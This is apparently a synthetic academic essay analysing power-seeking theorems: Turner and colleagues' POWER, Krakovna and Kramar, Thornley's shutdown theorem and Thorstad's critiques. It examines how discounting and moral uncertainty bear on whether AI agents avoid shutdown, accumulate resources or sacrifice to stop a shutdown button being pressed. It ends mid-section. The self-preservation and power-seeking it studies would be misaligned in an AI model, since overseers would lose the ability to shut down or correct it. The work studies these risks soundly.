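# Time Horizons in Power-Seeking Theorems and in Moral Theories

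## What do power-seeking theorems say, and how could they apply to moral uncertainty?

Power-seeking theorems give conditions under which most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep a wide range of later outcomes within reach. Before any such theorem was proved, Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of this tendency, for a class of idealised decision problems.

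Moral uncertainty, which is studied in a separate literature, is the condition of an agent that does not know which moral theory is correct. The theorems could apply here because, if options are useful on most moral theories, an agent unsure which theory to follow has reason to keep its options open. Whether that follows depends partly on time, because some of the theorems hold only for agents that care about later times almost as much as about the present, and moral theories differ widely in how much the distant future counts.

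### Markov decision processes

The theorems use the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transitions (rules that determine the next state from only the current state and action), and a reward for each state (a number for how good it is to be there). The reward function, which is the full list of rewards, represents the agent's goal.

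Alexander Turner explains the theorems with a small example in the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. An agent begins at *start*. From there it can go to *candy* or *wait*, and from *wait* it can go to *chocolate* or *hug*. *Candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* are terminal states, which means that an agent that enters one stays there and collects the same reward at every later step. Modellers often represent a machine's shutdown as a terminal state.

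How the agent should act depends on its discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a quarter. An agent is farsighted when its γ is close enough to 1 that rewards keep most of their value over the delays that matter in the decision.

Suppose the rewards are 0 at *start*, 0.6 for *candy*, 0.1 for *wait*, 0.9 for *chocolate* and 0.3 for *hug*. With γ = 0.5, going straight to *candy* is worth 0.6 in total, while waiting and then taking *chocolate* is worth 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 5.4 and 7.38. Waiting is better whenever γ is above 0.625. The goal is the same in both cases, and the best choice changes because a higher γ gives later steps more weight.

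### POWER

Turner and co-authors start from a philosophical view on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure of a state s, written POWER in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ), the optimal value, is the largest discounted sum of rewards that an agent starting from s can obtain for a given reward function. E is the expectation, or average, over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward at s, because the agent is already there and can't control that reward. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, is the inverse of this total, and multiplying by it turns the discounted sum of later rewards into a weighted average per step.

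In the example, let each state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. *Candy* then has POWER 1/2 at every discount factor, because an agent there has no choice left and 1/2 is the expected value of a single draw. *Wait* has POWER 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. The POWER of *start* changes with γ. When γ is near 0, it is close to 2/3, because only the reward of the next state counts and the agent can choose between two. It rises towards 3/4 as γ approaches 1, because the agent in effect picks the best of three terminal states.

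Two features of POWER matter for any application to ethics. First, it depends on the chosen distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Second, an action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The theorems therefore need separate conditions for when an action seeks POWER and when it tends to be optimal.

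### The meaning of "most"

In the theorems, "most goals" refers to a count over permutations of a reward function, not to the goals that agents are likely to have. Each permutation reassigns the same rewards among the states. An action is optimal for most goals if, for every initial reward function, at least as many permutations make it better than the alternative as make it worse. A tie satisfies this definition, so a separate proof establishes when the reverse claim fails.

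There are 120 ways to assign the five rewards above to the five states. For an agent with γ very close to 1, only the terminal states matter. *Candy* has the highest of the three terminal rewards in 40 arrangements, and waiting is optimal in the other 80. For an agent with γ near 0, only the next state matters, and each choice is optimal in 60 arrangements.

The count gives each arrangement equal weight, however likely or unlikely it is that anybody would hold such a goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are more probable than others, because designers try to specify good reward functions. The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something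 harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem makes entering it optimal for most goals. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same, so their number would not attract it. Thorstad points out that this reply gives up the style of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

### Credence and expected choiceworthiness

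The standard vocabulary for moral uncertainty comes from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020). One of its opening cases is a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. The government knows all the relevant facts, including that the tax would leave people alive today worse off but would, on balance, benefit people in the future. It still does not know what to do, because it does not know how to weigh the interests of the two groups.

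An agent's credence in a moral theory is the probability it assigns to that theory's being correct. The choiceworthiness of an option, on a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is correct. Expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, with credences as weights:

EC(A) = C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A) + …

Suppose the government has credence 0.6 in a theory that counts only people alive now and credence 0.4 in a theory that counts all future people equally. The tax scores −10 on the first theory and +40 on the second, while doing nothing scores 0 on both. The tax has an expected choiceworthiness of −6 + 16 = 10, so a government that maximises expected choiceworthiness imposes it, even though it thinks the tax is more likely wrong than right.

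MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by analogy with ordinary uncertainty. The thousandth digit of π is either necessarily a 7 or necessarily not, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Moral truths may be necessary too, and an agent who is uncertain about them is in the same position. Under the main rival, My Favourite Theory, the agent follows whichever theory they have the highest credence in. The problem is that the result depends on how theories are divided up. An agent with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different theories that give extra weight to the worse off would have to act as a utilitarian, even when all 98 of the others imply the opposite.

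Philosophers dispute both rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, some hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on its beliefs about them. Others doubt that the scores of rival theories share a common scale, which averaging them would require.

### The argument from moral uncertainty to power-seeking

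With both sets of terms in place, the argument runs:

1. On most moral theories, having options is valuable.
2. An agent uncertain among moral theories acts on a credence-weighted mixture of them.
3. The mixture is farsighted.
4. So the agent preserves its options and acquires resources.

The second premise has a direct formal counterpart in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020), which represents moral theories in a Markov decision process. Each theory has a credence and a choiceworthiness function, which serves as a reward function. If the theories share a scale, the credence-weighted sum of these functions is itself a reward function that an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise. An agent that followed My Favourite Theory would not mix the theories and would evaluate the future by only one of them.

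This explicit set-up also weakens one criticism of the theorems. In 2023, Turner added a note to the blog post calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because, in his view, it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in the training of real systems. That is a serious objection to using the theorems to make predictions about trained systems, but it has less force when they are applied to an agent that is assumed to maximise expected choiceworthiness.

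Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding terminal states. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) contains a contrasting conjecture that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not set out to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This conjecture is also unproved, and an agent could keep its own options open without disempowering anyone.

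The first premise is the weakest part of the argument if the theorems are meant to support it. In the theorems, "most" refers to a count of the ways to shuffle rewards among states, whereas a morally uncertain agent assigns credences to a handful of theories. Thorstad makes this point about agents in general, arguing that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Swapping rewards between states yields agents that avoid shutdown, but this agent still shuts itself down. Moral theories are an even less random sample than the goals of machines. No one arrives at utilitarianism by shuffling which outcomes are good, and swapping the values of helping and robbing a stranger doesn't produce a serious theory.

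It may seem that the theorems already make room for credences, since they cover probability distributions over reward functions as well as single ones. But the distribution in the theorems represents an observer's uncertainty about which goal the agent has. The agent itself knows its goal and pursues it. A morally uncertain agent has to act before it knows, and this changes the calculation. POWER averages the best result for each goal taken separately, whereas the uncertain agent looks for the best average. The difference shows up in the earlier example if the agent divides its credence equally between two theories, with no reward at *start* or *wait*:

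| Terminal state | Theory A | Theory B | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Candy* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *Chocolate* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *Hug* | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

For any γ above 0.6, waiting is better on both Theory A and Theory B. Under this distribution, *wait* has POWER 1 and *candy* only 0.6. Yet an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness chooses *candy* at every discount factor, because after waiting it would still not know whether to take *chocolate* or *hug*. Waiting becomes attractive again if the agent expects to learn which theory is correct before it has to choose. So an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness across theories may give up options even when every theory favours keeping them.

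A defender of the first premise can argue theory by theory instead of counting. Money and time help an agent to relieve suffering, keep promises and protect people it cares about, so a good deal of ordinary morality gives some value to having them. This more modest claim leaves open how far an agent should go to get them. Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines, that power would help to achieve many goals and that agents will therefore pursue it. Money would serve many of a person's aims, but that doesn't mean the person would rob a bank, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals.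 For a morally uncertain agent, the theories it takes seriously and its credence in each provide that information.

The rest of this discussion concerns the third premise, that the mixture is farsighted, because several of the results depend on it. In a follow-up post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, Turner describes the original theorems as applying to an agent that does not discount the future at all, though some later results hold at every discount factor. Moral theories do not supply this assumption. The two theories in the carbon-tax case disagree about discounting, and an agent uncertain between them could end up with a discount factor above or below a threshold like the 0.625 in the first example, where the same rewards favour *candy* below the threshold and waiting above it.

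## Which power-seeking results require a farsighted agent?

Some power-seeking results hold for any discount factor γ, but the ones about avoiding shutdown need an agent that discounts little or not at all. Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is optimal for most goals at every γ if one action offers all the futures of another, step for step. Few environments are that symmetrical, and the results for less symmetrical ones, which include shutdown avoidance, apply only at γ = 1. Two later papers study shutdown with discounting. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) derives a minimum discount factor that depends on the environment. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that more patient agents will give up more to influence their own shutdown.

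| Result | Tendency | Discount factors |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 | Choosing an action whose futures contain a copy of another action's futures | All, from 0 to 1 |
| Turner and colleagues, Proposition 6.12, Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 | Ending up where more long-run outcomes are available, and avoiding shutdown | γ = 1 |
| Krakovna and Kramar, Theorem 2 | Avoiding shutdown in a new situation | Above a threshold that depends on the environment |
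| Thornley, Third Theorem | Paying to prevent or to cause shutdown | Any that makes the agent minimally patient, with the cost rising with patience |

### Results for every discount factor

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a world of eight states. From *start*, the agent can go left, go right or shut down. Shutting down leads to *off*, where the agent stays forever. Going right leads through an entrance into a room with an upper and a lower state, where the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left room has the same layout, except that an agent in its upper state must move to the lower state at the next step. An agent that enters a room can't go back to *start*.

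Turner and colleagues compare actions by describing each possible future by the discounted time the agent spends in each state, which they call a visit distribution. If the agent goes right and then stays in the upper state, the values are 1 for *start*, γ for the right entrance and γ²/(1 − γ) for the upper state. The set of futures after going right contains a copy of the set after going left, because swapping each state in the left room with its counterpart in the right room turns every future on the left into one on the right.

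Proposition 6.9 uses this symmetry. If a goal makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards of the two rooms produces a goal that makes going right strictly better. Different goals produce different swapped goals, so going right is strictly better for at least as many goals as going left is. The argument works for a γ of 0.1 as well as for 0.99, because the agent reaches a state and its counterpart at the same step and therefore discounts them equally. Going right also lets the agent settle in the upper state, a future with no counterpart on the left. Because of this extra option, the claim that going left is optimal for most goals is false whenever γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

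Proposition 6.6 is the corresponding result for POWER. With independent uniform rewards, as in the earlier example, *off* has the same POWER as *candy* (1/2), and the lower state of the right room has the same POWER as *wait* (2/3). In the lower state of the left room, the agent can stay or alternate with the upper state. It gets the better of the two rewards at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, but has to accept the lower state's own reward at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. This gives

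POWER(left lower, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| γ | *Off* | Left lower | Right lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.584 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

The two rooms tie at γ = 0, where only the next step counts. At every higher γ, *off* has the least POWER and the right room has the most. A short-sighted agent and a farsighted one would agree about which of these states leaves more options open but disagree about the size of the differences.

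Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase at once removes options and adds none, so optimal policies tend not to do it. But they say the required symmetries are hard to satisfy. The futures must match at every step, including the states the agent only passes through, so it isn't enough for one action to lead to more final outcomes than another.

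The earlier example with *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* fails this test. An agent can reach *candy* in the first step, but an agent that waits must spend a step in *wait* before it reaches anything else, and no relabelling of states removes that extra step. As a result, keeping options open can be the worse choice in most arrangements of the rewards. Let the five rewards be −1, −2, −4, −8 and −16, and let γ be 0.5. *Candy* is then worth its own reward, and waiting is worth the average of the reward at *wait* and the better of the rewards at *chocolate* and *hug*. Each penalty is twice the next smaller one, so waiting is better only if the penalty at *candy* is larger than both of the penalties in that average. That happens in 50 of the 120 arrangements, and taking *candy* is better in the other 70. When γ is very close to 1, waiting is better in most arrangements.

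### Results for an agent that does not discount

At γ = 1, the theorems assume that the agent is average-optimal, so it maximises its long-run average reward per step. Rewards over any finite number of steps don't affect this average, so passing through low-reward states doesn't lower it if the agent can leave them. Only the states where the agent ends up matter, which makes the matching much easier to find.

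In the eight-state world, the long-run outcomes are staying in *off*, staying in the left lower state, alternating in the left room, staying in either state of the right room, and alternating in the right room. Alternating in the right room is never better than staying in the better of its two states. Proposition 6.12 implies that a state with access to a larger set of such outcomes has at least as much POWER for most goals, whatever happens before the agent reaches those outcomes. Theorem 6.13, the corresponding result for optimality, shows that an average-optimal agent tends to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes.

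Shutdown avoidance follows from Corollary 6.14, which compares one state where the agent could stay for ever with all the other long-run outcomes together. For most goals, an average-optimal agent does not end up in that one state. If the state is *off*, the agent can't leave it, so it must avoid entering it. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a final "game over" state, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore average-optimal for most goals, including goals unrelated to the game's score.

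The corollary is about where the agent ends up, which in general doesn't determine its next action. A robot that could idle for ever in the centre of a room will tend not to settle there, but it may well pass through. The results do determine an action when the agent must choose between two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other.

The restriction to γ = 1 was more visible in an earlier version of the paper, titled *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. That version assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution, and it related power-seeking to optimal behaviour only in the limits where γ approaches 0 or 1. At γ = 0, no action is favoured over another. As γ approaches 1, the probability that a set of terminal states contains the agent's best destination approaches the set's share of all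 the terminal states the agent can reach. In a small grid from a standard AI textbook, 10/11 of reward functions make it optimal to avoid a particular terminal state. The final version added results for every γ and dropped "farsighted" from the title, but its argument about shutdown still requires an agent that doesn't discount.

Turner and colleagues extend part of the γ = 1 case to agents that discount slightly. Lemma 5.3 shows that POWER is continuous in γ, including at γ = 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at all discount factors close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the environment. Suppose that one state offers an immediate choice between two terminal states and another offers a choice among three after one forced step. With uniform rewards, the first state's POWER is 2/3 and the second's is 1/2 + γ/4, so the second has more when γ is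 above 2/3. With ten forced steps, γ must be above about 0.960, and with a hundred, above about 0.996.

There is no such lemma for optimality. Turner and colleagues leave to future work how average-optimal behaviour relates to optimal behaviour at γ just below 1, and their conjecture about accumulating resources concerns this same range. For a single reward function, the set of optimal policies changes only a finite number of times as γ rises, so above some level it stays the same. Part of the difficulty is that no single level works for every reward function. For example, an agent choosing between a reward of 0.999 and a reward of 1 that comes one step later switches to the later reward only when γ exceeds 0.999.

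### Gridworld experiments

Edouard Harris, with help from Simon Suo, measured how POWER changes with γ in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes of square cells. Each cell had a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Harris calculated the optimal policy for many such reward functions and averaged the results to find the POWER of each cell.

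On a grid of three by three cells, the centre had more POWER than the corners. An agent in the centre can reach any cell within two steps, while an agent in a corner needs four to reach the opposite corner. In a larger maze, the result depended on how far ahead the agent looked. For a short-sighted agent, POWER was about equal at all the junctions, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends. As Harris raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99, POWER became concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. For a short-sighted agent, two junctions with the same number of exits had about the same POWER. A farsighted agent had more POWER at the junction within seven steps of every cell than at the other, which was at least ten steps from some cells. The same pattern appeared in an irregular maze of 220 cells.

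Harris's claim that the absolute level of POWER always rises with γ holds in these mazes, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in general. In the left room of the eight-state world, POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.583 as γ goes from 0 to 1, because the agent can't stay in the upper state even when it is the better one.

The experiments show that a short-sighted agent also has options worth keeping, but they differ from a farsighted agent's. It benefits from being at the nearest junction, even if that junction is far from everything else. A farsighted agent benefits from a central position and may have to cross several less useful cells to get there. Harris suggests that farsighted agents could therefore compete for the same few positions, and in later experiments with two agents, those with unrelated goals did tend to interact competitively. These measurements all concern the POWER of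 positions under optimal play, so they do not show how often a trained agent would go to such positions.

### Thorstad's account of shutdown

The distinction between these groups of results is easy to miss. Thorstad sets out versions of Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 and concludes that in the eight-state world, at any discount factor, most goals favour going right over going left, and going left over shutting down. According to a footnote, Turner and colleagues' own argument about shutdown uses Corollary 6.14, which involves no discounting, but Thorstad sets the corollary aside to keep the mathematics simpler.

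The comparison between right and left is correct, but Proposition 6.9 does not cover shutdown in this example. An agent that shuts down visits only two states, *start* and *off*. An agent that goes right visits at least three: *start*, the entrance and one of the states in the room. Swapping states can't turn a visit distribution over two states into one over three, so going right contains no copy of shutting down. The same is true of going left.

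The conclusion is also false. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 to six of the eight states and 0 to the other two. There are 28 ways to place the zeros.

- In 7 of them, shutting down is optimal and going right is not. Six of these have one zero at the right entrance and the other anywhere except *off*. The seventh has zeros in both the upper and lower states of the right room.
- In 6 of them, going right is optimal and shutting down is not. These have one zero at *off* and the other anywhere except the right entrance.
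- In the remaining 15, both actions are optimal or neither is.

Going right therefore loses the count by 7 to 6 at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, a single zero at the entrance no longer matters, and going right wins by 7 to 1. So a majority at γ = 1 can disappear with any discounting, even at γ = 0.999. The stakes are small in that case, since the agent would lose only one step's reward by going through the entrance. Going left and going right both avoid shutdown, and counted together they win by 7 to 2, so the example doesn't show that shutting down is best overall.

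Thorstad's parallel claim about POWER is true. POWER leaves out the reward of the agent's current state, so a low reward at the entrance does not reduce it. With uniform rewards, the right entrance has POWER 2/3 at every γ, compared with 1/2 for *off*. This is another case where an action leads to more POWER without being optimal for most goals.

These corrections make the theorems narrower than Thorstad assumes, so they do not help the theorems against Thorstad's criticisms. They strengthen the objection from Dreamland, the closed network of harmless states that Thorstad puts in place of *off*. Dreamland meets the copy condition, for which three states are enough if the agent can stay in each of them or move to either of the others. One state can stand in for the right entrance and the other two for the upper and lower states of the right room. Proposition 6.9 then implies that at every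 discount factor γ, entering Dreamland is at least as good as going right for most goals, whereas the theorems support avoiding *off* only at γ = 1.

A defender of the theorems could accept this result, but Thorstad replies that designers could then easily remove the threat by giving their agents a Dreamland to enter. The defender could instead treat Dreamland's states as much the same, but then the argument about shutdown can't rely on counting states either. The defender could try to limit this problem by counting only outcomes that differ in some way the agent might care about, but that requires information about the agent's goals.

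For a morally uncertain agent, the moral theories determine which outcomes are different. No serious theory distinguishes between counting one sheep and counting another, so all of Dreamland would be a single outcome. The same would be true of any set of futures that differ only in morally irrelevant ways, however many states the modeller uses to describe them. This reply works for both short-sighted and farsighted agents because it doesn't depend on when the outcomes occur.

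### A threshold for trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar ask what an agent will do in a situation unlike any in its training. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fits the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

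In the formal model, the agent faces a new state where it can shut down or do something else. From there, it can't reach any state it visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Since training gives the agent no information about the rewards of the new states, swapping those rewards always produces another goal that fits.

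The proof compares shutdown with a recurrent state, one the agent can keep returning to. The discounted visit count, V, is the sum of γ^(t−1) over every step t at which the agent is in that state. If the agent enters the state at step k and stays there, V = γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ).

1. Suppose that a goal makes shutdown optimal and that V is greater than 1. The agent collects the shutdown reward once, while it would collect the recurrent state's reward V times in discounted terms. The shutdown reward must therefore be the larger of the two.
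2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the larger reward V times by staying in operation, or the smaller one once by shutting down. Shutdown is no longer optimal.
3. Repeat the swap with each of the n recurrent states for which V is greater than 1. Every goal that favours shutdown produces n goals that favour avoiding it. None of these appears twice, because the position of the large reward shows which swap produced it.

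At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

Whether V > 1 holds depends on the discount factor γ. If the agent can enter a state at step 2 and stay there, γ must be above 0.5. If it can enter only at step 11, γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) must exceed 1, so γ must be above about 0.835. For step 101, the threshold is about 0.967. In an environment with one recurrent state for each of these entry steps, an agent with γ = 0.6 has n = 1, so the theorem guarantees only that half of the goals avoid shutdown. The guaranteed share is two thirds with γ = 0.9 and three quarters with γ = 0.97. Below 0.5, the theorem gives no guarantee.

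These thresholds are fairly low because the model counts the shutdown reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent collects the reward of *off* at every step after shutdown. Under that convention, *off* would have the highest possible discounted visit count, 1/(1 − γ), so no recurrent state could exceed it and the proof would fail at every γ below 1. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. Combined with a shutdown reward that counts only once, this favours survival, because each further step in operation can add value but never subtract it.

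The choice of convention matters for moral theories because most of them assign value to what happens in the world after the agent shuts down, when the people it might have helped or harmed go on living. It would be odd to count the value of that outcome for a single step but the value of the agent's continued operation for many. A morally uncertain agent is closer in this respect to Turner and colleagues' model, in which the results about shutdown require γ = 1.

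Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to a different assumption, that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases, so they are unlikely to treat all goals that fit their training as equally plausible. If this is right, n/(n + 1) is not the probability that a trained agent will avoid shutdown, even when γ is well above the threshold.

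### Patience and the shutdown button

Thornley's Third Theorem is about a single agent rather than a count of goals. Humans can shut the agent down by pressing a button, and the theorem shows how the agent's patience affects what it will give up to influence whether they press it.

Thornley represents each possible course of events by a list of numbers, one for how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. If someone presses the button, the list ends there. The agent is minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would accept an earlier loss for a large enough later gain, and would refuse an earlier gain that came with a large enough later loss. The theorem also assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, complete (for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them), and independent of which other options are available. Finally, the agent must be indifferent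 between two courses of events that have the same numbers and the same time of shutdown.

A patient agent may prefer to keep running, prefer to shut down partway through, or be indifferent between the two. If it prefers to keep running, its patience means that it would accept some loss now to keep running and do better later. By transitivity, it prefers that course to shutdown, so it will accept a loss to prevent the button from being pressed. If it prefers shutdown, the same reasoning shows that it will give up an earlier gain to ensure shutdown. If it is indifferent, it will accept a loss to bring about either one when the later result is good enough.

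Thornley's example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If shutdown would prevent the later discoveries, it would then also give up 50 facts now to avoid being shut down. An agent with a constant discount factor γ would do so only if γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. If the 101 facts come ten steps later, the most that the agent would give up now is 101 × γ¹⁰, which is about 0.1 facts at γ = 0.5, 35 at γ = 0.9 and 91 at γ = 0.99. The amount the agent would give up increases steadily with γ, so there is no single threshold for farsightedness here.

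The theorem doesn't determine whether the agent will make sacrifices to prevent shutdown or to cause it. A patient agent that expects to do harm if it keeps running will make sacrifices to be shut down. This matters for the argument from moral uncertainty, because a farsighted mixture of moral theories could favour preventing shutdown or causing it. Thorstad makes a related point about Thornley's framework. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, particularly if the people making it explain how serious their concerns are. An agent that cares about the consequences could reasonably come to prefer shutdown once it receives the request.

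A farsighted agent may also not seek power if its preferences are incomplete. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. In one small gridworld, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The trained agent chooses at random between the short and long runs, and collects as many coins as it can in either. It plans ahead within each run but doesn't try to make the run longer. Thorstad objects that this can be very wasteful, because the agent is just as likely to choose the short run even when the long one offers far more coins.

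Thornley considers the more direct solution of training agents to be impatient by giving them less reward for later achievements. An agent that cared only about the next step would sacrifice nothing now to influence a later shutdown, but it would also be nearly useless, since each of its actions takes up a step. Any increase in patience makes the agent more useful and also willing to sacrifice more. Thornley sees the key question for this approach as whether designers can ensure that interfering with the button requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

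## How farsighted must the agent be?

How close to 1 the discount factor γ must be depends on how long a time step lasts and how long the agent has to wait for its extra options. An agent with a γ of 0.99 is patient if it acts once a year and extremely impatient if it acts once a second. The theorems specify neither the step length nor the delay, because their time steps have no set length, so the claim that agents with γ "near 1" keep their options open means little until someone specifies both.

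### Time steps and real time

With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its value after 69 steps. That is most of a human lifetime if a step is a year, but just over a minute if a step is a second, in which case a reward an hour away has almost no value. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) raises this problem for learning algorithms. Someone who picks γ = 0.9 without knowing the units of time may get an agent that hardly distinguishes between delays, or one that ignores everything beyond the present moment.

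Raising the discount factor γ for one unit of time to the power of the time step's length keeps an agent equally patient when the step changes. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) builds this rule into its model. A γ of 0.99 per year becomes about 0.99997 per day and 0.9999999997 per second. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) rescales γ this way even in a comparison that does not rescale rewards or learning rates, because shorter steps would otherwise make the agent shortsighted.

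A yearly discount rate, ρ = −ln γ, is often easier to work with than the yearly discount factor γ. A reward t years away has weight e^(−ρt). For small rates, ρ is close to 1 − γ, so a γ of 0.97 per year is a rate of about 3%.

The difference between steps and real time matters when software acts for people. In the bargaining experiments of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), each language model's prompt sets a discount factor per round of offers. A round takes seconds, but the business deal proceeds only as fast as people review and approve it. The paper therefore separates the agent's "strategic" patience across rounds from the "economic" patience of the company it represents. An agent that discounts by a tenth per round could make large concessions within a minute, although a minute's delay costs the company almost nothing.

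### A choice between stopping and waiting

A small example shows how much patience an agent needs. Suppose the agent can either stop now in a state that gives it a reward r in every period forever, or wait d periods with no reward and then settle permanently in the best of k other states. All the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

Stopping is worth r/(1 − γ). If M is the highest of the k rewards, waiting is worth γ^d × M/(1 − γ), because the same kind of reward stream starts d periods later. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears on both sides and cancels, so waiting is better when

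r < γ^d × M.

For a given M, the right-hand side is a number between 0 and 1, and the probability that a uniform r falls below such a number is the number itself. The probability that waiting is better is therefore γ^d × M for that M. The expected value of the highest of k uniform draws is k/(k + 1), so averaging over M gives

P(waiting is optimal) = γ^d × k/(k + 1).

With three states to choose from, this is 0.75 × γ^d, which exceeds one half when γ^d exceeds 2/3.

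| Delay in periods | γ must exceed | Chance that waiting is optimal at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.960 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 27% |

These thresholds happen to equal the ones for POWER in the earlier comparison of two terminal states with three, but here they concern which action is optimal.

Adding options does little to make up for impatience. Because k/(k + 1) is always below 1, the chance that waiting is optimal cannot exceed γ^d. Even with a million states to choose from, waiting is optimal less than half the time if the delay cuts the value of rewards by more than half.

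In the example, the agent gets no reward while it waits. If each waiting period instead had its own random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, the probability with three states would be 1/2 + γ^d/4, which is above one half at every positive γ. The agent therefore needs patience because of the reward it gives up while waiting. Zero reward is a reasonable assumption for a charity that helps nobody for ten years while it builds an endowment, but not for one that can raise money and help people at the same time.

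The threshold also depends on how much the outcomes differ. If all rewards lie between 0.9 and 1, the best of three states is only slightly better than the state where the agent could stop now. Waiting is then optimal more than half the time only if γ^d is above about 0.974.

For a single known goal, the optimal policies stop changing once γ is above a certain level. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) calls this level the Blackwell discount factor and proves that any policy that is optimal for a γ above it is also average-optimal. The paper also derives an upper bound on it from the rewards and transition probabilities. The results for γ = 1 therefore also apply to a discounting agent whose γ is above the level for its goal and environment.

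Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), fills part of the gap that Turner and colleagues had left between average-optimal behaviour and behaviour at γ just below 1. It shows that, for all but a negligible set of reward functions, the policies that are optimal in the limit as γ approaches 1 lead to the same long-run outcomes as the average-optimal ones. In the example, the probability that waiting is optimal approaches the average-optimal figure of 3/4. But this result doesn't show how quickly the probability approaches that figure. With a delay of 100 periods, it is still only 27% when γ = 0.99.

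### Delays in years

If the delay is T years and the yearly rate is ρ, the condition γ^d > 2/3 becomes e^(−ρT) > 2/3. Waiting is therefore optimal for most draws of the rewards only when T is less than ln(1.5)/ρ, or about 0.405/ρ.

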